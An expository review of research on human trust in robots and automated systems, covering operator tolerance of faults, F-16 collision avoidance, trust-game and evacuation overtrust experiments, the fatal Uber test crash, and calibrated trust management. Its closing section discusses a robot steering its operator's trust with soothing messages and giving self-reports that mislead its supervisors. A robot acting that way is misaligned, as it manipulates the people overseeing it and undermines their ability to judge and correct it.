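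In this model, the longer the record, the less effect each new failure has. This is a reasonable account of how an operator becomes less alarmed, but it applies only if the operator learns how each surprise ended.

Long studies of real machines are rare. Wang (2025) examines more than 200 hours of test flights between 2021 and 2023 with an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. Wang treats trust as varying with conditions, rather than as a fixed level that a list of factors can predict. That seems right, but the autonomy was working normally on these flights, so the study reveals little about reactions to surprises.

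Experienced operators may also be good at distrusting one unreliable robot without distrusting the rest. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes an experiment in which pilots worked with one unreliable drone and several reliable ones. The unreliable drone demanded more mental effort, but the researchers found no evidence that it worsened the pilots' opinion of the others. Lyons, one of the researchers, stressed that the finding needs replication. The experiment also had no comparison group of beginners, so it can't show whether the pilots' experience made the difference.

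### A machine that takes the controls from a pilot

F-16 pilots have had to accept a system that takes control without their permission. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolls it level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot. It is meant for pilots who have passed out or lost track of which way is up. According to ASASI's air safety slides, *Distrust of Automation* (2021), development began in 1983 or earlier, and pilots fiercely resisted the system despite its potential to save their lives.

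Pilots can switch the system off, so its designers could not ignore this resistance. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the three rules the designers followed, in order of priority: do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and avoid collisions. This order makes sense even though the system's purpose is to prevent crashes, because it cannot prevent any if pilots have switched it off.

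The rule about not getting in the way mainly prohibited nuisance activations, in which the system takes over even though the pilot has everything under control. To find out what pilots would count as a nuisance, the developers had them fly towards the ground and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to.

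Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that these flights produced a limit of 1.5 seconds. The system counts down to the last moment at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground, and acts when 1.5 seconds remain. Acting earlier would leave a bigger safety margin but would interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose. Pilots told the researchers that the system does not act sooner than they would. An alert pilot will therefore usually have pulled up already, so a takeover is a sign that something is wrong with the pilot.

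The designers also made the takeover easier to foresee. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move towards each other as the danger grows, and meet when the system is about to act. Pilots know the manoeuvre from their training.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Its reliability, the arrowheads and the familiar manoeuvre also helped. This is a good example of how to win over sceptical operators, but not of operators learning to tolerate unpredictable behaviour, because the designers studied what pilots do and built a machine that rarely surprises them.

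It is less clear how pilots would react if the system surprised them. Lyons and colleagues do not report any test pilot switching it off. But another pilot doubted that colleagues would forgive even one mistake, which suggests that acceptance depends on the system continuing to behave as pilots expect. This strict standard is understandable at low altitude, where a wrong manoeuvre could kill the pilot. But switching the system off is also risky, because a pilot who then passes out has no protection.

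The interviews also suggest that experience in a job can make people less willing to accept a machine. Test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that an older generation, used to flying by feel, was less willing to accept automation than younger pilots who had grown up with video games. At pilots' conferences, the researchers heard older pilots insist that automation could not replace them. If this is right, years of flying could make a pilot less accepting of a system, while hours spent with it could make the same pilot more accepting. Studies that measure only an operator's overall experience would miss this difference. However, the evidence is mostly pilots' impressions of each other, and the older pilots may have differed because of when they grew up rather than how long they had flown.

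Reputation can also partly substitute for experience. Some test pilots trusted the system before they had flown with it because they respected the engineers. Most pilots will never need it to save them, so they have to rely on what they hear. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions good publicity after the system was credited with saving its first F-16, over Syria, and ASASI includes visibility among the things that built trust. Such stories are good evidence that the system can save a pilot, but they don't show how often it takes over when it shouldn't.

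### Bomb-disposal crews and vacuum-cleaner owners

Some of the best-known stories about patience with robots come from people who use them every day. Some soldiers wanted the same bomb-disposal robot back after a repair because they had worked with it in danger, and some Roomba owners tidied their floors to suit the robot's limits. Both groups put up with a good deal, but interviews cannot show whether experience made them more tolerant.

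The soldiers may have valued what they knew about the robot, such as how its arm behaved on a slope, and they may also have been fond of it. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving some crews their own robot back and others an identical one with the same software and faults. The crews' knowledge would be equally useful with either robot, so if those with their own robot were more patient, attachment would be the more likely reason.

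Studies of robot vacuum owners have a different problem, because the owners chose to buy the robot and to keep it. Suppose 100 people buy one, and 40 return it within a month because its wandering annoys them. A researcher who interviews the remaining 60 a year later will find a tolerant group, even if nobody has become more tolerant since buying it. To find out whether living with a robot changes people, the researcher would have to question all 100 at the start and keep track of the 40 who returned it.

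## Do people forgive a robot less readily than a person?

Crews who put up with a robot's faults may still be less patient with it than with a colleague who had the same faults. The older view is that people forgive a robot less readily because they expect machines to be nearly perfect but know that other people make mistakes. Madhavan and Wiegmann took this view in *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (2007), arguing that people are more critical of a computer aid's failures than of a human partner's, and so lose more trust in the aid after the same error.

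Alarcon (2021), in *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*, describes an experiment by de Visser and colleagues that fits this view. People guessed the next number in a pattern with advice from a computer, an on-screen character or a person. They trusted the computer most at first, but their trust in it fell fastest when the advice became less reliable.

The rival view is that people treat machines much as they treat each other. Nass and Moon found that people are polite to computers and return their favours, even though they say computers have no feelings. If this habit extends to mistakes, an error should reduce trust in a robot about as much as it would reduce trust in a colleague.

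Even if people lose as much trust in a robot as in a person, they may act on it differently. In *The dynamics of trust*, which used a simulated industrial control task, people's trust affected how much work they gave both human and automated partners, but less strongly for human partners. Perhaps people find it awkward to take a job away from a colleague.

### Expecting perfection

Researchers call the belief that automation should work almost perfectly the "perfect automation schema". Gibson, Capiola and colleagues (2023), in *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale*, describe it as high expectations before a failure and little forgiveness afterwards. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues, 2015) reports two studies in which people used imperfect automated aids and answered questions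 about their expectations and about "all-or-none thinking", the idea that a machine either works or doesn't. People who scored higher on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after errors, but high expectations made no significant difference to how much trust people lost.

An operator can expect more of a robot than of a person and still lose almost the same amount of trust in each after a mistake. Suppose an operator expects a robot to get 99 turns in 100 right and a firefighter to get 90 right. Guo and Yang's model of trust could represent these expectations as 99 successes and one failure for the robot, and 90 successes and ten failures for the firefighter. If successes and failures count equally, one more wrong turn lowers trust in the robot from 0.99 to 0.98 and trust in the firefighter from 0.90 to 0.89.

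Now suppose the operator thinks in all-or-none terms. They believe there is a 95 per cent chance that the robot works properly, in which case it gets one turn in 100 wrong, and a 5 per cent chance that it is broken and gets half of them wrong. After a single wrong turn, the chance that it is broken becomes

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 0.72$$

The operator now expects the robot to get only 63 per cent of its turns right, down from 97 per cent.

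Forgiving a robot less readily than a person may be harsh, but it is not necessarily unfair. A tired firefighter who misses one door will probably notice the next, while a robot with a cracked sensor may keep missing doors. If a robot's errors tend to come from lasting faults, an operator should lose more trust in the robot than in the firefighter.

### A game for real money

Alarcon's report covers a US Air Force Research Laboratory project that compared human and robot partners, with 953 participants online and 204 in person. Each participant played a game as the banker, with their partner as the runner. In each of five rounds, the banker lent the runner money, and the runner collected boxes in a virtual maze and sent money back. Bankers kept the money they had at the end. The runner was supposedly either a person or a robot, but its behaviour was always a recording.

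The runner did well in the first two rounds. In the next two, it returned only half of the loan, for one of three reasons:

- **Poor ability:** it ran into buildings and missed boxes.
- **Poor integrity:** it collected as many boxes as before but kept most of the money it had promised.
- **Poor benevolence:** it mostly collected red boxes, which earned money only for the runner.

The banker's loss was the same each time, so any difference between these conditions should come from the reason for the loss.

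The project's first study used only the broken promise. *Exploring the differential effects of trust violations in human-human and human-robot interactions* (Alarcon, Gibson and colleagues, 2021) reports no significant difference between human and robot partners. The second study had only human partners, and poor ability damaged trust most. Later studies compared people with robots using all three reasons, as did two papers by the same group, *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues) and *Differential biases in human-human versus human-robot interactions* (Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues, 2023).

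| Comparison | Ratings of trustworthiness | Money lent |
|---|---|---|
| First study | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Third study, in person | The robot lost more after poor ability or benevolence | No difference |
| Fourth study, online | The person lost more overall, with no difference after a broken promise | No result given |
| Conference paper, 44 people in person | No significant difference | People lent the robot more after it let them down |
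| 2023 paper | People and robots differed on ability, benevolence and integrity | No difference |

Alarcon concludes that people are biased against robots, which fits the third study but not the fourth.

The bias also seems to lie in how people react to a failure rather than in what they expect beforehand. Alarcon and colleagues predicted that people would initially rate the robot as more able than the person and lend it more money. Neither prediction held in the conference paper, which fits poorly with the theory that robots disappoint people because they seem perfect at first.

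In the fourth study, people who scored higher on all-or-none thinking did think the robot was less benevolent after it failed. This is odd, because all-or-none thinking is a belief about whether machines work, and it suggests that some people read bad intentions into a robot's failure.

The in-person comparison was not entirely fair. The robot, a NAO, sat near the participant, moving and talking, while the human partner went to another room. NAO's human-like appearance may also have made people treat it more like a person. It is also strange for a robot to keep money it can't spend, so participants may not have known how to interpret its selfishness.

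The study in the conference paper had only about seven people for each combination of partner and reason, and Alarcon and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small. Its participants may also have taken part in the third study, in which case the two results are not independent.

The loans are more relevant to tolerance than the ratings. No comparison that reports loan results found that people cut their loans to the robot more than those to the person. Alarcon also describes an experiment by Xie and colleagues in which people worked with a drone partner that was supposedly either a human or a robot. Participants reported more trust in the human but behaved the same way with both. People may therefore judge a robot more harshly than a person while relying on it just as much.

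### An error or a choice

Kox and colleagues also used a human soldier in their experiment, in which an explosion went off in front of students on a simulated military mission. Half of the 44 students followed the robot and half followed the soldier, both on-screen characters. The students with the soldier met the person controlling the character beforehand, while those with the robot believed it was autonomous.

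Both guides blamed the explosion on a weak sensor in one mission and on a choice to save time in the other. Kox and colleagues expected students to forgive the soldier more readily for an error and the robot more readily for a risky choice. The table shows average ratings on a five-point scale, just after the explosion and again after the explanation. Before the explosion, the averages were all around 4.

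| Explanation and rating | Human soldier | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 2.3 → 3.1 | 2.4 → 2.9 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.1 → 3.8 | 3.2 → 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.0 → 3.8 | 3.0 → 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 2.4 → 2.8 | 2.3 → 2.9 |
| Choice: benevolence | 3.1 → 2.7 | 3.3 → 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 3.1 → 3.3 | 3.1 → 3.1 |

Explaining an error repaired all three grounds of trust (p < 0.001), although ability stayed well below its original level. Explaining a choice repaired only ability (p < 0.001), while integrity did not change significantly and benevolence fell further (p = 0.002). The difference between the two explanations' effects was significant (F(4, 168) = 8.79, p < 0.001, effect size η² = 0.17). But average trust was almost the same for both partners (F(1, 42) = 0.02, p = 0.88) and changed similarly over time.

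The recovery in ability after an error is surprising because the guide had just admitted that its equipment was inadequate. Some students seem to have blamed the sensor rather than the guide. One wrote that the soldier "trusted his device", and another that the robot "bases its decisions on what its sensors detect". This distinction makes sense for a soldier with a faulty detector, but a robot's sensors are part of the robot.

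The comparison of explanations has two weaknesses. The guide that blamed its sensor also admitted failing to give good advice, which sounds like an apology, while the guide that had made a choice defended it. Every guide gave an explanation, so some of the recovery might have happened without one.

The similarity between the soldier and the robot needs even more caution. Ratings typically varied by about 0.9 points between students, so with 22 in each group, the margin of error for a difference between partners is about half a point either way. Most effects of the explanations were only slightly larger than that, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between partners. The soldier scored only 2.7 out of 5 for human-likeness and the robot 2.2, so students may have treated the two alike because neither seemed very human.

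Students liked the guide less when it had chosen to put them at risk. But their willingness to take it on another mission, the closest measure of tolerance, did not differ significantly between explanations or between partners.

### Judging intentions and outcomes

The expectation that people would forgive a robot's choice more readily came partly from *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021). For that work, 5,904 people in the United States read short stories in which either a person or a machine did the same thing. Between 150 and 200 people judged each version.

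In one story, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can either save half of them for certain or take a 50 per cent chance of saving everyone. When the attempt to save everyone failed, readers judged the algorithm much more harshly than the politician. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that the politician got credit for trying to do the right thing, while the algorithm just seemed defective. Readers judged the two about equally when they chose to save half the town.

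Hidalgo and colleagues combined dozens of such stories in a statistical model:

$$\text{wrongness} = a + b_1 \times \text{harm} + b_2 \times \text{intention} + b_3 \times \text{harm} \times \text{intention}$$

Harm and intention are readers' own ratings, on scales from 0 to 1, and *a* is a baseline. The value of b₁ is 0.345 for machines and 0.182 for people, and b₃ is 0.303 for machines and 0.513 for people. When readers see no intention, going from no harm to the greatest harm raises wrongness by 0.35 for a machine and 0.18 for a person. When they see full intention, it raises wrongness by 0.65 for a machine and 0.70 for a person. Readers are therefore more lenient towards people than machines for accidents, but not for deliberate harm.

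Hidalgo and colleagues' summary is that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. This is a useful rule of thumb, but in the model, harm counts almost twice as much against a machine when readers think it acted intentionally. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* therefore goes too far in calling intent irrelevant to how people judge machines.

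The tsunami story does not entirely fit the rule either, because readers judged the politician much more favourably than the algorithm even when the gamble succeeded and everyone survived, despite the identical outcomes.

The model is rough, and Hidalgo and colleagues call one of its assumptions "heroic" because whether the actor is a person or a machine also affects how much harm and intention readers see. They also repeated an earlier experiment in which people blamed a person for diverting a runaway train to kill one miner instead of four, but blamed a robot for not diverting it. With 200 participants, they found only a slight, non-significant difference in the same direction.

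### Why do the findings disagree?

People may expect less of machines as they gain experience with them, which could explain some of the disagreement. Kox and colleagues cite newer research in which people initially overestimated the human partner instead, or trusted both equally. But Alarcon and colleagues found no difference between partners in 2021 and several differences in 2023, and public expectations are unlikely to have changed that much in two years.

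The type of failure may matter more. Alarcon suggests that people need to know why a partner failed before they can judge a robot differently from a person. This would explain why a broken promise with no visible reason produced no difference in the project's studies. But it does not explain Kox and colleagues' results, because their students heard a reason every time.

Kox and colleagues think a more realistic experiment might have produced a difference. A real soldier would share the danger, whereas a robot has no life to lose. In their on-screen experiment, neither partner was at risk. Yet Hidalgo and colleagues found clear differences using only written stories. Perhaps people reading those stories could imagine a real politician, while students looking at a computer-generated soldier saw a character in a game. Hidalgo and colleagues also had far more participants, which made differences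 easier to detect.

The difference in tasks may be the best explanation. Hidalgo and colleagues asked readers how wrong an action was, while Kox and colleagues asked students how far they trusted a partner they still had to follow. Someone can condemn a decision without expecting the partner to repeat it. The robot guide also explained its priorities, unlike the algorithm in the tsunami story. *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, by Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, cites psychological research suggesting that people treat human-like robots more like humans. Students may have treated the robot guide this way because it explained its reasons.

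People may also be more sceptical of a robot when it gives moral advice than when it leads the way. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, some participants distrusted a robot adviser even when they agreed with it. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Operators could similarly distrust a search robot that decides which casualty to reach first, even if they readily let it choose a corridor.

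Pressure could widen the gap. Pearson and colleagues (2016) had 126 people choose a route for a military convoy when a person and an automated tool disagreed about which was safest. Trust in the person rose as the perceived risk increased, and trust in the tool fell as the workload increased. But in an experiment by Sanders and colleagues, described by Alarcon, people were more likely to choose a robot for a bomb-disposal task that would have put a person's life at risk.

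Neither the Air Force game nor the military mission allowed people to dismiss a partner that had failed them. Bankers had to lend at least a dollar, and students had to keep following their guide. A better test of tolerance would let people pay a small amount to replace the partner after a failure, with human and robot partners both out of sight and speaking over the same radio. If people paid to replace the robot more often than the human after the same mistake, they would be less tolerant of the robot, whatever they said about trust.

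## When does tolerance become overtrust?

Tolerance becomes overtrust when an operator accepts more from a robot than its abilities justify. Replacing a robot after a single mistake may be too strict, but keeping it no matter what it does endangers everyone nearby. More tolerance is therefore not always better, though many experiments on robot apologies and friendly voices count any rise in trust as a success.

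### Calibrating trust instead of maximising it

*Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams* (Ososky, Schuster and colleagues, 2013) argues that designers should aim for calibrated trust rather than as much trust as possible. How far a person should rely on a robot also depends on that person's own ability, since a robot that does a task poorly may still be the right choice if the person would do it worse.

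According to Ososky and colleagues, a robot need not be perfectly reliable, as long as people can predict and understand what it does. They cite a survey by Carlson and Murphy in which ground robots ran for only 6 to 20 hours between failures. An operator who knows this can plan for a breakdown. Ososky and colleagues also recommend warning people about a robot's limits in advance.

The same argument applies to tolerance. Suppose a search robot makes 100 unplanned turns, of which 90 avoid a real hazard and 10 are faults. Its operator cannot tell them apart and lets 60 per cent of each kind continue. If the robot is given a friendlier voice, the operator allows 90 per cent of each. If it instead sends a picture of what it has detected, the operator allows 90 per cent of the justified turns but only 20 per cent of the faults.

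| | Justified turns allowed (of 90) | Faults allowed (of 10) | Total allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original robot | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Friendlier voice | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Picture of the hazard | 81 | 2 | 83 |

In a study that counted only how often operators let the robot continue, the friendlier voice would score better than the picture, even though operators let through more than four times as many faults with the voice. The numbers are invented, but any feature that makes people accept surprises without making the robot safer, such as a friendly or human-like design, could hide faults in this way.

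An apology can also turn tolerance into overtrust. Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* describes online simulations in which a robot took a roundabout route to a meeting room and later offered to guide people out of the building in an emergency. Apologies and promises could restore people's trust, depending on when the robot made them. One message was, "I had trouble seeing the room, but I fixed my camera." Participants had no way to check this claim, which the robot could have made even if its camera was still broken.

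### Following a robot through smoke

Wagner's group had first studied evacuations with simulated mazes. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) recruited 235 people online for two experiments. Each person had to escape two mazes and could choose whether to follow a robot guide. Some robots went straight to the exit, while others wandered before finding it or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. Reported trust fell by 53 per cent after poor guidance, and people's decisions to use the robot largely matched their reported trust.

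In a pilot study, some participants followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was.

The group then staged an emergency in a real building, reported in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led volunteers one at a time to a meeting room. It took 13 of the first 26 straight there, but with the other 13 it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteers read an article, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in by.

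Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports that all 26 participants followed the robot during an emergency. The researchers then tested 16 more people with robots that seemed even less dependable. For several of them, the robot stopped moving on the way to a room before the emergency, and an experimenter said it had broken down. People questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

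*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stayed beside it, as did all 13 who had not seen it fail. Robinette gave R&D World a slightly different count, in which 37 people followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit.

Most of these results are weaker evidence of overtrust than they seem. People in a fire tend to leave by the door they came in through, and crowding at such exits can be deadly. An evacuation robot is useful because it can send people another way. The hallway the volunteers had entered through was also full of smoke, so trying a back exit was reasonable. Following the robot towards a blocked room is much stronger evidence, but only six people took part in the version where it gave wrong directions.

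The sample is also too small to rule out a modest loss of trust. Even if only four in five people would follow a robot that had gone round in circles, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that all 13 participants would follow it.

Participants may not have felt in danger, since they gave the emergency low scores for realism. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* adds that they may have followed the robot out of politeness, or because they thought they had to in order to complete the experiment. Few noticed the exit sign, and Wagner and colleagues accept that someone who does not realise they have a choice may not be showing trust.

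A later virtual-reality experiment, *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, addresses some of these problems. The researchers let participants explore a virtual building freely and told them that they could leave by any exit. In a second building, the robot got lost twice before a simulated shooting began, and then gave poor advice. For a comparison group, the robot switched itself off when the shooting began, which showed what people did without advice. UC Merced, where Holbrook works, reports that over half of the participants in one of the team's simulations delayed evacuating because a robot told them to stay.

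The clearest evidence of overtrust comes from the group's study of simulated decisions about whether to kill, because the robot's advice made people's decisions worse. Participants had to tell enemies from civilians. UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* reports that their first choices were right about 70 per cent of the time, but that accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, after they heard the robot's unreliable advice.

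### Does danger make people more cautious?

A fault can do more harm in a dangerous place, which gives operators a reason to be less tolerant. The maze experiments fit this idea. A bad experience with the robot reduced people's decisions to follow it by 30 per cent when they were playing for a bonus of up to a dollar, and by 50 per cent when they had to escape in time for their character to survive.

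In the smoke-filled building, hardly anyone abandoned the robot. *The Development of Overtrust* (2021) suggests that feeling in real danger may increase overtrust, perhaps because people hand responsibility to the robot. Wagner and colleagues suggest that stress may make people focus on the most obvious way out. A frightened person may not look for an alternative to weigh against the robot's advice.

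But the experiment does not show that danger made people follow the robot. All 42 volunteers faced the smoke and the alarm, so nobody knows how many would have followed the robot without them. The robot's physical presence could also have made it harder to ignore than one on a screen.

Wagner and colleagues also stress the difference between an evacuee and an operator. An evacuee can only follow the robot or ignore it, while an operator can stop it. Who is in danger may matter too. An operator outside a burning building has good reason to be careful on a casualty's behalf and is calm enough to study the map. A firefighter inside, facing smoke, is more like the volunteers and may follow the robot without thinking.

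### A supervisor who stopped watching

Overtrust can also develop when nothing seems to be happening. In March 2018, a car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator on board to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board published the findings of its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

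The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because she was looking at her phone. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes. The NTSB found that she began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The car had few other safeguards. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car did not recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and that the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking was off while the car drove itself. The investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

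The investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. The accident-analysis website Visual Expert called it surprising that they still treated the operator's inattention as the main cause, since people become less vigilant after monitoring an automated car for even a short time. This is a fair criticism of the job Uber had created, but looking at a phone throughout the trip goes well beyond a lapse in attention.

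Complacency differs from tolerance because an operator who is not watching the robot cannot decide to accept what it does. A record of interventions would not distinguish the two.

A single crash can show that a person assigned to supervise a machine may stop doing so, and that this can be fatal. It is not enough to estimate how often this happens, because investigators do not examine the many drives on which a distracted operator did not crash. It also does not establish that this operator trusted the car too much, since people also look at their phones out of boredom.

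### Rejecting a robot that is right

Closer supervision would catch more faults, but a suspicious operator may also overrule a robot that is right. Webb and colleagues designed a firefighting game in which a robot's good decision could look like disloyalty. Players put out some fires alone and needed the robot's help with others. Halfway through, the robot declined a call for help because it was helping someone else evacuate, which the player could not see. It told 19 players only "I'm busy" and told the other 19 that it had to help someone leave the building first. It was available again after 30 seconds.

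| Average trust (out of 10) | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The difference at the end was significant (p = 0.026). But on a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, scores fell by almost the same amount in both groups, 6.4 points out of 100 without the explanation and 5.8 with it. Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the fall without the explanation was statistically significant, but the two falls are too similar to show that the explanation helped.

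As in Kox and colleagues' supply mission, people could not check the explanation. It was true, but a robot that was simply stuck could have sent the same message and might have regained just as much trust.

People may be especially quick to suspect a robot they have just met. "Swift trust" is the provisional trust that lets strangers start working together at once, as emergency teams often must. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024) studied it with 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter. Each participant searched a former department store in Bristol for imaginary gas leaks with two small wheeled robots, which hidden researchers drove. Some checks required a robot's help. For half the participants, the robots stopped answering calls for three minutes. Their tablets first warned of a possible communications problem,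 then showed "Robot is unavailable" after any further call.

Participants trusted the robots less after the interrupted missions than after the normal ones. They also sent more messages to the robots in the interrupted missions, about 35 compared with 12, though people naturally call again when they get no answer. But they completed about as many joint checks as in the normal ones, so they kept using robots they trusted less. They may have had little choice, because they could not do those checks alone.

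In the interviews, participants interpreted the same silence from the robots differently. One thought the robots were "doing something selfish", while others assumed they had more important work. Another first suspected a signal problem and began to doubt the robots' integrity only after three or four failed calls. Some also thought one robot was much faster than the other, although the two had identical hardware and moved at similar speeds. First impressions can therefore be too trusting or too suspicious, and a temporary team has little time to correct them.

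### Keeping trust sufficient for the task

*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) proposes keeping trust good enough for the current task, instead of trying to repair it after a violation. The paper calls this "satisficing" trust. The amount of trust a team needs changes during a mission. An operator may trust a slow robot enough to let it map an empty building, but not enough to let it move among injured people.

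Before a mission, the team would learn how the robot makes decisions and agree when a person should take control. During the mission, a computer would estimate trust from signs such as movement, gaze, heart rate and how often people override the robot, and compare this with the level of trust the task requires. If trust was too low, the robot could explain itself, or a person could take over some of its decisions so that the task required less trust. If trust was too high, the robot could warn people about its limits. Afterwards, the team would review whether another response would have worked better.

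Sufficient trust is only a minimum, and Ososky and colleagues' argument adds a maximum:

$$\text{trust the task requires} \le \text{operator's trust} \le \text{trust the robot deserves}$$

Suppose a robot deserves a trust of 0.8 and its operator's trust is 0.6. Mapping an empty building requires only 0.5, so no change is needed. Moving among injured people requires 0.9. Persuading the operator to raise their trust to 0.9 would meet that requirement, but it would be overtrust because the robot deserves only 0.8. The only safe solution is for a person to take more control.

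Researchers have tested several parts of this proposal, but not the whole system. The firefighting study tested an explanation, and the Bristol experiment showed that an interruption can damage swift trust. In the Bristol data, changes in trust also correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. This correlation is suggestive, but the sample was small and people may have moved in step with a robot simply because it was going their way. Webb and Hunt report no test in which a computer estimated trust during a mission and used the estimate to change a robot's behaviour, and they acknowledge that the evidence for their measures needs strengthening.

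### Should a robot steer its operator's trust?

One objection is that steering trust is manipulation. A robot that responds to its operator's doubts with soothing words treats a reasonable suspicion as a problem to remove. Designers cannot avoid influencing trust, since even a plain grey box makes some impression, but they can choose how they influence it. Showing the operator the hole in the floor that explains the robot's behaviour gives them evidence, while a soothing tone only changes their mood. A reasonable rule would be to allow only messages that help operators distinguish faults from surprising but justified behaviour.

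A robot's own reports may also be a poor guide to how much an operator should trust it. If a cracked sensor wrongly registers a clear floor, the robot will report that the floor is clear just when the operator ought to worry. Warnings from the robot cannot solve this, because it has not detected the fault. The limits on trust should therefore come partly from people who have tested the robot, and the operator needs some independent way to check what it reports.

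The measurements could also mislead the system. Webb and Hunt list heart rate as a possible sign of trust, but suggest that it might also reveal how dangerous the surroundings are. A firefighter's racing heart may have nothing to do with the robot, and a robot that interpreted it as distrust could start explaining itself when the firefighter most needs to concentrate. Overrides are easier to interpret, though operators also take over out of impatience. Until researchers can separate these causes, using such signals in the review after a mission would be safer than letting them change the robot's behaviour during it.

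The most serious practical problem is that the proposal relies on people to take control when trust is insufficient. The operator in Tempe could take control but did so only 0.02 seconds before the impact. Handing over control works only if the operator is paying attention and has time to understand the situation. This is easier with a search robot, which can often stop and wait for its operator to look at the screen, than with a car travelling at 39 miles per hour.
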